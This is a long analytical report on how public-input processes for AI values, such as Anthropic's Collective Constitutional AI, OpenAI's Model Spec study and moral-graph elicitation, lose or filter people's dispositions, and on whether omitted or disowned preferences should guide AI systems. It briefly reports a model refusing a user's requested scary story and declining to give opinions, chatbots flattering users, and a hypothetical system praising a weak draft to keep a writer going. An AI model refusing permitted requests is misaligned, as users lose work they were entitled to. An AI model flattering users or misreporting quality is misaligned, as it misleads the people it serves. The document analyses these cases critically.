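Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used related methods on Shakespeare, whose known works contain 884,647 words, including 14,376 that he used only once. Good's formula implies that about 1.6% of the words in a newly discovered work would not appear in the known ones. In 1985 a scholar attributed a forgotten poem of 429 words to him. The formula predicts seven new words, close to the actual nine, but scholars still dispute whether Shakespeare wrote the poem.

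Opinions are harder to count than words, because researchers have to decide what counts as one theme. If a second researcher merged 20 of the single mentions into larger themes, 40 would remain, and Chao's minimum would fall from 60 to about 27. The calculation also assumes that statements are independent, so it is less reliable when participants copy one another. If someone deletes all one-off remarks as noise before counting, f₁ is zero and both formulas indicate that nothing is missing.

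A more basic problem is that both formulas cover only themes that people have some chance of mentioning. Suppose the invented example had another 1,000 themes that nobody would ever volunteer, because they are taboo, too obvious or held without people realizing it. The researchers would still count 60 themes that occur once and 30 that occur twice. The hidden themes would not change either estimate, however many statements were collected.

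The 2026 study of AI gives a rough illustration. Of the 51 values and traits on its list, four came up once and four came up twice, out of about 4,700 mentions. By Good's formula, the chance that the next mention would be of a new value is about 0.1%, and by Chao's, there are at least two unseen values. Nine values on the list, including social recognition, never came up. That is consistent with a minimum of two, but nothing in the answers suggested there were as many as nine. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could count them only because they were already on the list.

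## Deliberative polls and collective constitutions: what drops out at each stage

Deliberative polls let people discuss a subject before they answer questions about it, and collective constitutions let them write the statements themselves. Both can bring up matters that a fixed questionnaire would miss. But somebody still has to choose the participants, the opening material and the contents of the final document, and any of these choices can leave out a disposition.

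### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to give ordinary people a say and have them deliberate, two aims that tend to conflict. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that American reforms such as primaries and referendums gave the public more say but reduced deliberation, since most people know little about the issues. Opinion polls have the same weakness.

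The organisers interview a random sample of people and send them a briefing with arguments for and against particular proposals, then bring them together, usually for a day or a weekend. Each discussion group prepares questions for a panel of competing experts and politicians. According to Fishkin and Luskin, participants complete one questionnaire at the first interview, another on arrival and a third at the end. Moderators learn to intervene as little and as neutrally as possible, according to a synopsis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

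Participants write the questions for the experts, but the organisers write the questionnaire. What UK Thinks' *What is deliberative polling?* explains that a panel of experts provides the briefing. Organisers often ask people from rival camps to check it for balance. This should stop either camp from slanting the arguments about a proposal, but it doesn't help a proposal that neither camp has made. If a group raises a new concern, the experts may well discuss it, but it won't affect the published percentages unless the questionnaire covers it.

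A poll from October 2025 shows how much the choice of topic limits a discussion before it begins. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI. The poll, like the law, covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. It left out generative AI, even though some people's main worry might be chatbots. The organisers also surveyed control groups, which help to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. The samples were small, with margins of error of about seven points for the national one and 14 for Colorado.

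Companies sponsor such events too. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other firms had 503 people in India and the United States discuss AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both assume that people will use agents. One question at an earlier Meta forum, mentioned in Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". A participant who wanted no agents at all could still say so in his group, but only by objecting to the question.

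### Do people conform when they speak in a group?

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, and far less often when they could write their answers privately. Group discussion might therefore make people hide unpopular views.

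Dissent is easier in a deliberative poll than in Asch's experiments, because members of a randomly chosen group usually disagree already and give their final answers on a private questionnaire. Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested for distortion in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more alike, more extreme or closer to the views of their more privileged members, though groups did show a faint tendency to become more alike. Fishkin was one of the researchers, so the study was not an independent check, but it drew on a lot of data.

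These results are evidence against the claim that speaking in a group generally distorts the final answers. They are weaker evidence about embarrassing subjects, because the polls dealt mostly with public policy. Suppose the novelist takes part in a deliberative poll on AI writing assistants. He can admit in the private questionnaire that he likes praise, if it asks, but in the discussion he will probably argue for frank criticism, as everyone else does. Nobody then hears a case for praise, and others who share his taste may conclude that they are unusual.

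### Who could help write Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis for Collective Constitutional AI. Polis is an open-source website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Participants cannot reply to a statement, and the two organisations did not organise discussions.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and geography. It invited only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. The researchers had received more spam in pilot studies without this screening.

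Huang and colleagues describe the screening as a way to remove people with no familiarity with generative AI, but it was stricter than that. Someone who used ChatGPT every day at work and never talked about it would have failed. They assumed that the screening would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and many of the 58% would have failed the screening too. People who take no interest in AI will still have to deal with it at the bank or the doctor's, and they may want different things from it than enthusiasts do.

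### The seed statements

Participants had to vote on 30 existing statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write their own. The researchers had entered 21 seed statements as examples, so the earliest participants had little else to vote on. Seven of the seeds came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were meant to be controversial, such as one on putting marginalised communities first and another on protecting free speech even when it is offensive.

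Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference to the result, because the final pool held 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The published texts give some support to this. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear in the finished constitution, some merged with participants' statements. Somewhat fewer than half of all statements were included, so the seeds did about as well as the rest. Five of the seven seeds from Anthropic's constitution reappear, compared with four of the other 14. But some of Anthropic's seeds, such as the one about not endorsing torture, would have been popular whoever had proposed them.

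The pilots suggest that the seed statements influenced what people wrote, though counting the statements that survived can't show whether they did. Without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope, so the researchers added them. A participant who has just voted on a row of sentences beginning "The AI should" has learned to write that kind of sentence, and is less likely to write that he gets lonely at night and that the chatbot is the only one who answers.

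### From 1,127 statements to 275

The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. (The paper's figure of 34 votes per person seems to come from dividing by the number of statements.) Moderators then reduced the statements to 275.

The 852 statements the moderators removed represent fewer than 852 lost values, because they included duplicates, nonsense and statements too badly phrased to understand, along with hateful, offensive and irrelevant ones. The moderators also tried to rewrite statements before deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Huang and colleagues don't say how many statements were removed for each reason, so the number of distinct values lost could be a handful or a few hundred. They published the raw data, so someone could count.

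The hateful statements are the clearest case of a disposition that people expressed and moderators removed. Whether the moderators were right to remove them is a separate question. A less obvious case is the statements removed as irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which moderators deleted because a model could not report anything. The person who wrote it was still expressing a view about privacy and crime, and the technical objection has since weakened, because an AI agent with access to email could report a crime.

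### How group-aware consensus works

The researchers ranked the 275 remaining statements by group-aware consensus. Polis's standard method records each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then reduces each row to a point on a two-dimensional map and groups people whose points lie close together. Here it found two groups, A and B, so the score was

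group-aware consensus = estimated share of A who agree × estimated share of B who agree

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so this statement would just miss it. The table applies the formula to invented statements, assuming that group A contains 70% of the participants.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | Score | Result |
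|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 | Out |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | In |
| 100% | 60% | 88% | 0.60 | Out |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | Out |

The statement that passes has less support overall than two of those that fail. The formula is meant to work this way, to stop a large group from imposing its views on a small one. It also sets a very high threshold, since two groups that agree at the same rate must each reach about 85% agreement. A "pass" vote lowers the score just as a "disagree" vote does, so a statement about something people have never considered will score badly even if nobody opposes it.

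The scores are also reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. Statements received at most about 140 votes on average. If half came from each group, a statement with a true score of 0.72 could easily have scored anywhere between about 0.62 and 0.82. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close enough to the cutoff that chance could have determined whether they passed it.

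The formula favours dispositions that nearly everyone recognises and is happy to endorse. It works against tastes that divide people, tastes that are common in only one group, and anything embarrassing. Suppose 60% of each group would like an AI system to praise their work, and all of them admit it. The statement scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so it fails even though most people have the taste and everyone voted honestly. If a third of those people deny it, the score falls to 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

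### From 275 statements to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cutoff for agreement at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar so that their unchanged training method would be likely to work. This makes sense as engineering, but the length of a company document, rather than a judgment about how much agreement was enough, determined which public statements were included. They mention that they could instead have kept every statement and given the more popular ones more weight in training.

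The statements that failed included "AI should have emotion" and "AI should not give advice". The first resembles the wish for human-like behaviour that a minority of PRISM participants expressed. The paper also gives two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements, and the finished constitution doesn't mention the conflict.

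Three people then merged similar statements, reducing ten about objectivity and bias, for instance, to four. The researchers did not want to give an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it independently. As a result, the constitution no longer shows which subjects people kept returning to. Anthropic's own constitution had no rule against repetition, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

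The last change was to reword each principle as an instruction for choosing between answers, since training involves comparing them. The merged statement that AI should never control, rule or lead humans became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." This turned a prohibition into a comparison, which selects an answer even when both are bad. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the resulting 75 principles beside the company's 58 and estimates that about half the concepts overlap.

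Researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics. One of its principles was to choose the least scary response, and when a user asked for a very scary story about death, it declined. People who agreed that an AI should not be scary were probably not thinking of scary stories that a user asks for. The model also matched the opinions of every American political group less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because its principles on impartiality encouraged it to refuse more often to give an opinion.

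### Is the agreement empty?

Critics doubt that the agreement Polis finds is really consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial. Its leader could see no connection between the statements the software identified as points of agreement. Polis groups people by how they vote without considering what the statements mean, so two people can agree with "The AI should be fair" and want opposite things.

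Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that searching for broad agreement tends to reward vague statements. They quote the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities"; "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable", also in the constitution, are further examples. But some of their evidence is wrong. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the values on which the project found agreement, although voters rejected that statement.

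The vagueness may come more from the breadth of the task than from the formula. The most popular statements Connor reports from a 2018 Polis exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, are quite specific. Residents agreed by 612 votes to 29 that traffic needed to improve, especially on Scottsville Road, and by 143 to 4 that developers with a financial interest had too much influence. They were discussing a town they all knew, while Anthropic's participants had to write rules for every conversation a chatbot might have, and rules that general are often vague whoever writes them.

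### OpenAI's prompts and participants' criteria

OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about particular conversations. About a third of its participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI generated prompts to cover 12 of the Spec's principles, such as expressing uncertainty, being empathetic and not responding with erotica or gore. None of the 12 is about flattery, so flattery would come up only if a prompt on another subject raised it.

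OpenAI also supplied the four answers that people ranked for each prompt. It generated three to represent different opinions and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o. A participant who wanted a different kind of answer could describe it in a comment but could not rank it.

The company tested how well the Spec matched public opinion by having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on data that included human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's text. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

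OpenAI's internal review rejected or deferred some preferences that participants had openly stated and researchers had recorded. The website LLMBase reports that participants supported erotica for consenting adults and more tailored political content. OpenAI deferred the erotica for further research and rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

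The 80% figure measures agreement with answers ranked under the February 2025 version of the Spec, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the new one. In October 2026, OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style and reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

### Criteria that only their authors saw

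The CoVal dataset, from the same study, preserves more of what people wrote. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Nobody else saw an added criterion, so only the person who wrote it rated it.

Suppose the novelist writes "Start with what is good" and gives it a 10. About 17 people worked on the average prompt. The other 16 might all have wanted the same thing without thinking of it, or they might have found it childish. The dataset can't show which. The same problem arose with the invention of the computer, which few people named unprompted but many chose from a list. On Polis, other people would have voted on his suggestion if the moderators had approved it.

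Some of Hitzig and colleagues' criteria had only one rating. When they score a model's answer against the full set, they weight each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 counts the same as one that a single person rates at 10. This is a reasonable compromise, but it can't show how people who didn't rate a criterion would have rated it.

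Language models cleaned the criteria before publication. They removed remarks such as "I like this", which did not follow the instructions, as well as anything unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or excessively subjective. Deleting subjective criteria from a collection of values is risky, since a person who wants an answer to make him feel better is being subjective on purpose. About 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues don't report how many the models removed, but they accept that the cleaning may reflect the models' quirks.

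The full set averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, and the core set usually has four. As with Anthropic's statements, the smaller number doesn't mean that three-quarters of the preferences disappeared, because one core criterion can combine several similar ones. But conflicting preferences do drop out. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core set includes neither request.

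The shorter core set predicts which answers people like nearly as well as the full set. In a follow-up study with 982 participants, both versions identified the preferred answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The full set matched the group's overall ranking in 75% of comparisons and the core in 76%. On the original answers, the full set did slightly better, with 61% against 58%. But the editing could remove a minority's wishes completely without changing these figures much, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

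### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation so that a value could win without being popular at the start. They tried it with 500 Americans, who each chose one of three difficult requests to an AI system, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed each participant about how the system should respond.

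If someone answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to when choosing. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the person can edit. Participants then read stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. When a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network of 85 values is the moral graph.

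The researchers rank the values with PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C also gets some credit for the votes that B received. A value can therefore rise even if few people would have thought of it. Women who had considered an abortion mentioned "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As more votes came in, it climbed to the top of the PageRank results, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is one value in one scenario, but group-aware consensus has no comparable way of recognising experience.

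About 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought that their value had ended up in a fair position. People who began with more ideological statements were no less satisfied than the others. Their approval should not settle whether the process captured their values, given how readily people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had not given. A man who believes that abortion is murder may approve of a card about finding older people to confide in and still hold that belief, which the graph leaves out.

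The language model GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and it was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by showing other participants a story in which the same person moves the opposite way. The researchers also left out the conflicts they could not resolve, which arose about 4% of the time.

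The word "wiser" selects for values that people admire. The novelist might tell the chatbot that he likes praise, but few participants would think a man wiser for giving up honest criticism in favour of compliments. They would be more likely to endorse his taste for praise if the card described it as encouragement that keeps a writer working. The graph would then include the respectable part of that taste but not the vanity.

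### Where each loss occurs

In this table, "documented" means the organisers reported the exclusion or change. "Inferred" means the procedure makes such a loss likely, but nobody has shown it happened.

| Stage | Never asked | Denied or kept quiet | Expressed, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Documented: Anthropic's project excluded people who had not recently discussed and read about generative AI, and OpenAI's those who could not read English | – | – |
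| Choosing topics, seeds and prompts | Documented: the Colorado poll left out generative AI. Inferred: seeds and ready-made answers steer people away from other concerns | – | – |
| Discussing, voting and rating | Documented: nobody else could rate a criterion that a CoVal participant wrote | Inferred: people don't argue or vote for wishes that embarrass them | – |
| Moderating and cleaning | – | – | Documented: moderators removed hateful and "irrelevant" statements. Inferred: some deleted remarks expressed values found nowhere else |
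| Selecting | – | Inferred: denial lowers the score of a taste that would have failed anyway | Documented: statements below 0.723, conflicting CoVal criteria and unresolved conflicts in the moral graph |
| Merging and rewording | – | – | Documented: repeated ideas became one, and slogans became values cards. Inferred: prohibitions lost force as comparisons |
| Company review | – | – | Documented: OpenAI rejected tailored political content and deferred erotica for adults |

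## Whether missing or disavowed dispositions should guide AI systems

Developers who find that a survey or constitution missed a disposition still have to decide what to do about it. One argument is that leaving out something people value will harm them, so an AI system should take it into account. Another is that people disown some of their dispositions for good reason, so the system should ignore those. These arguments are mostly compatible, since the first is a reason to know about a disposition and the second is a reason not to satisfy it.

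### An unmentioned need for rest

Suppose the novelist asks an AI system to plan his ten free hours a week and tells it only that he wants to write. He also needs rest, but he is a little ashamed of this and doesn't mention it. Let his welfare be the square root of his hours of writing plus the square root of his hours of rest, so that each extra hour of either adds less than the one before.

| Hours of writing | Hours of rest | Welfare |
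|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If he used to write for one hour a week, writing more will improve his life up to five hours, then make it worse. A system that maximises writing alone will keep increasing his hours to ten. Someone who checked its work after the first few weeks would have seen only improvement.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person values several goods, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the system's goal includes only some of them. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted good will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could score better by shifting resources from it to a good that its goal includes.

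The harm may be limited. The novelist can't have less than zero hours of rest, so his welfare can't fall below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that welfare will eventually fall below any given level if two more conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, as it does when people benefit less from each extra unit of a good. Second, at least one unmentioned good must be able to fall far enough. For example, if the novelist's welfare were the sum of two logarithms instead of two square roots, it would drop without limit as his rest approached zero.

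They illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, and none of the four can fall below zero, the system will end up with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

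Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a more dramatic claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*: "A single blow and all value shatters." He thinks more than one omission from human values could do this, though not every omission would. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of discovery or friendship but doesn't care whether the discoveries or friendships are real.

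The essay relies mostly on arguments Yudkowsky made elsewhere, and its examples don't show how many human values are critical in this way. In the comments, one reader defending the essay conceded that there may be no such values. Another reader agreed that the relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

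*On the fragility of values* argues that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully included them in a goal, and fragile mainly when people first define them. The planning example gives this some support. If the system counted rest at half its true importance, it would plan eight hours of writing and two of rest, and welfare would be 4.24, or 95% of the best possible. A developer who can't tell exactly how much people care about something may therefore still do a lot of good by including it.

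### When an omission is harmless

For an omission to cause harm, several other things have to be true:

- The missing disposition is a wish for something that is good for people.
- This good competes with whatever the system pursues.
- The system pursues its goal hard enough to use up the resources that the missing good needs.
- Nothing restores the missing good in time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that more of any good always raises welfare, which is reasonable for rest but not for revenge. Goods also often don't compete with each other. An AI system can usually be polite without being any less accurate, and things can increase without anyone aiming at them. A reply to *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in huge amounts without trying to.

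A chatbot answering one question pushes far less hard toward its goal than a mind with the universe at its disposal would. But an agent that manages someone's calendar can easily use up all his free time. If he never mentioned needing rest, the argument then depends on whether anything would restore it.

A language model may already have learned about dispositions that surveys miss. It was trained on countless accounts of exhausted people, for example, so it might plan some rest without being told. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports a similar result in a simpler setting, where agents that learned by trial and error among simulated humans picked up information about what those humans wanted, although nobody had given it to them.

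A model may learn what people want and still not act on it. Ordinary chatbots can explain why people value honesty, yet they still flatter users. The model trained on Anthropic's public constitution was presumably also trained on many horror stories that people enjoyed, but its principles led it to refuse to write one. Text also contains attitudes that people disown. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites research that found in large collections of text the same biases that implicit association tests find in people. A developer who relies on training text to supply unspoken values will get these biases too.

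**People can correct the goal.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person update the system's goal at regular intervals, each time naming the goods that matter most to him then. They prove that this will keep improving his welfare, up to a point, if the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than he can react. The novelist could ask for more writing time when he has one hour and tell the system to stop when he has five.

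Correction depends on the person noticing what he is losing. In the model, he can judge his whole situation even though he can't put all of it into the goal. But a man who has persuaded himself that he doesn't need rest will approve of ten hours of writing. Correction should therefore work fairly well for dispositions that nobody thought to ask about, and badly for those that people deny to themselves.

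Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that leaves every unmentioned good as it is. The novelist would then keep his rest without having to admit that he wants it. They accept that this is hard when the list of unmentioned goods is long and unknown. Such a system would also preserve anything that was already bad, so if the novelist starts with nine hours of rest, it can't take any of them for writing.

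**A person's surroundings may show what they want.** In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice sends a robot across a room and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the middle. Alice has been living there and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been walking around it. Their algorithm simulates how Alice would have behaved under different possible preferences, then selects the preferences that make the room's present state most likely.

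Suppose the vase had a 95% chance of surviving if Alice cares about it and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and that we initially think she is as likely to care as not. When we see that it survived, the probability that she cares rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the vase stands in a corner where she never walks, it would probably have survived either way, so we learn almost nothing about whether she cares.

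Shah and colleagues found both results in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase in Alice's path but broke one far from her usual route. In another test, it saw apples in a basket and started harvesting more, although nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, since a robot might do what it infers people want instead of what they tell it to do. The method also couldn't discover that people want oxygen, because the air would contain it whatever they did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) similarly notes that a spotless carpet suggests people have deliberately walked around it.

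The method is less reliable for values because people don't arrange the whole world to suit themselves. A robot arriving in Gary in 1955 might have concluded from the filthy air that residents didn't mind smoke. Watching individuals leads to similar mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that a few actions often fit several combinations of preferences, false beliefs and biases. If the novelist's sofa is worn out, he may love resting, or he may have a bad back.

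### Desires that people disown

The argument from disavowal begins with the fact that people want some things nobody should help them get. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, John Harsanyi (1977) defended a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. If a novelist wants to sign with a publisher because he doesn't know it is bankrupt, a friend who talks him out of it respects his true preference.

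Someone may know all the facts, think clearly and still want his neighbour to suffer, so Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thinks that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person could not oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

In his 1995 chapter *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion an input filter. It removes a preference before anyone adds preferences up. An output filter, such as a legal right, counts every preference and then forbids certain results. In AI training, deleting malicious ratings from a dataset is an input filter, and a rule against helping with harassment is an output filter. Goodin prefers input filters partly because counting a wish to degrade someone insults that person, even if a rule later blocks the outcome.

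He also argues that we can often launder preferences without appealing to any standard outside them. People might agree to give up their wishes to interfere with one another if everyone else does too. They may also have preferences about their own preferences, which is the idea behind Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to control what he does. Giving him the drug satisfies one desire but frustrates another that he considers more his own.

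Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should train AI models to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, even when people prefer otherwise. They call this a "floor", above which models should adapt to different languages, customs and reasonable disagreements about values. They think the floor matches what people want from AI when they think about it carefully, whereas the approval people give during a conversation often rewards flattery.

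Physical punishment is one of their better examples, though they use it mainly to argue against copying majority views. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The figures count different people, and violent discipline may include more than hitting, so we can't subtract one from the other. But a model that learned parenting from what parents do would probably recommend more violence than parents believe in.

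One weakness of Kazeev and Phan's appeal to aspirations is that developers learn about people's aspirations largely by asking, and people may say they want accuracy because it makes them look good. Their second defence avoids this problem. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest advice and predictable rules. This seems right, but it would justify the floor even if nobody aspired to it.

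### What goes wrong if we discard them all

Harsanyi and Frankfurt give different reasons for ignoring a desire, and these don't always apply to the same desires. Harsanyi would exclude a man's spite even if the man were openly proud of it, but his reason doesn't cover a desire for a nap that someone is ashamed of. Frankfurt's reason applies only if someone wants a desire not to move him, and denying the desire in a survey doesn't establish that. The novelist may tell an interviewer that he dislikes praise and still be content to like it.

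Even a sincere wish to be rid of a desire can come from social pressure. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. A gay man who grows up there may deny his attraction to men and wish he didn't feel it. If an AI system treated that wish as his real will, it would side with the people who taught him to be ashamed. Goodin accepts in a note that a preference about preferences doesn't automatically outrank a stronger ordinary one, and that giving it priority requires a further argument, such as one about self-respect. One check is whether the man would still want to be rid of the desire if he lived among people who accepted it. That is hard to test, but it at least distinguishes him from Frankfurt's addict, who would probably want to quit no matter who he lived among.

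Many wishes that people deny are harmless. People may be embarrassed to want rest, time away from their children, or privacy from a spouse. If developers discard every wish that people disown, they will recreate the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, as happened with the novelist's need for rest.

Somebody also has to decide which dispositions to discard. Harsanyi admits he knows of no clear formal test for which interests are legitimate. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that the usual ways of laundering preferences rely on judgements that can't be derived from the preferences themselves, such as what counts as full information. Moderators of the collective constitutions made such judgements whenever they deleted a statement. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of the floor with the reasons for it, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge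 it. This is sensible, but whoever writes the first version will still have a lot of influence.

### Spite, love of praise and partiality to family

A developer might do three separate things about a disposition: find out about it, protect people from its effects, or build a system that satisfies it.

| Disposition | Why it is worth knowing about | Whom to protect | When to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
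| Spite | Some people do more damage when nobody can trace it | Possible victims | Never for its own sake |
| Love of praise | Raters may reward flattery without meaning to | The user, from false praise | When the praise is true and he wants it |
| Partiality to family | People may ask an AI system for unfair help | Outsiders competing for jobs or services | In private life |

Finding out what people hide is also risky for them, because a company that has this information could exploit it, leak it or have to hand it over to the police. Kazeev and Phan cite a report that 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. A developer usually needs to know only how common a disposition is, and can learn this without identifying anyone.

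The omission of spite from surveys and collective constitutions is no reason for an AI system to help people hurt each other, because satisfying spite isn't a good the system should produce. But it would still be dangerous for designers not to know about spite. Before letting AI agents act anonymously in a marketplace, its designers should consider the experiments in which people destroyed each other's money.

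Harsanyi's list of exclusions is too broad, though, because it includes resentment as well as malice. Some of the people who destroyed others' money seemed to be protesting against undeserved gifts. A system that ignored everything that sounded resentful would also ignore complaints about real injustice. It could instead refuse to help with revenge and still take the complaint seriously.

Both arguments have some force when applied to the love of praise. Praise may keep the novelist writing, so a system that never offered any could do him harm. He might also regret how much compliments affect him, as Frankfurt's addict regrets the drug. If he asks a chatbot not to flatter him, it should respect this even when he would enjoy the flattery. If he only told a survey that he prefers criticism, developers have much less reason to withhold praise.

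Kazeev and Phan also warn that, because overconfidence can help people persevere, a system that aimed only at getting a novel finished might learn to tell the writer that a weak draft was brilliant. They would rule this out by treating honesty as a limit on what the system may do, not as one benefit to weigh against others. The system could still choose what to emphasise, for example by beginning with the chapter that works.

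A woman may insist that she treats everyone alike and still spend much more on her own daughter than on a stranger's. Few people would want an AI system to correct this partiality. Yet theorists who exclude malice from social evaluation sometimes exclude this kind of concern too. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether kind or malicious. Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) likewise discusses altruistic and antisocial preferences together as candidates for exclusion ("laundering").

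There is a good reason to leave the mother's wishes for her daughter out of public decisions. The daughter's welfare already counts, and counting her mother's wishes as well would give her more weight than a child nobody loves. An AI system that allocates hospital beds should therefore be impartial in this way, but a personal assistant helping the mother choose a birthday present need not be.

The discussion below Yudkowsky's essay shows how easily people can blur this distinction. One reader wanted to get rid of the human tendency to favour one's own group and hate outsiders. Another asked whether he would also give up his special care for family, friends and lovers. The first reader replied that people could keep the care without the hatred. People could plausibly drop the hatred, but favouring relatives can still hurt outsiders.

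In the surveys that Kazeev and Phan cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan accept that using connections is a rational response to bad institutions, but they don't want AI systems to help with it, because this would strengthen the practice. Suppose a father in Beirut wants a job for his daughter and asks for help writing to a cousin who hires people at a ministry. Refusing may protect applicants without connections, but it also puts his daughter at a disadvantage if other applicants still use theirs. An assistant could help her prepare a strong application and decline to help him ask for special treatment, though he might reasonably feel let down.

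## How alignment datasets could correct for the gaps

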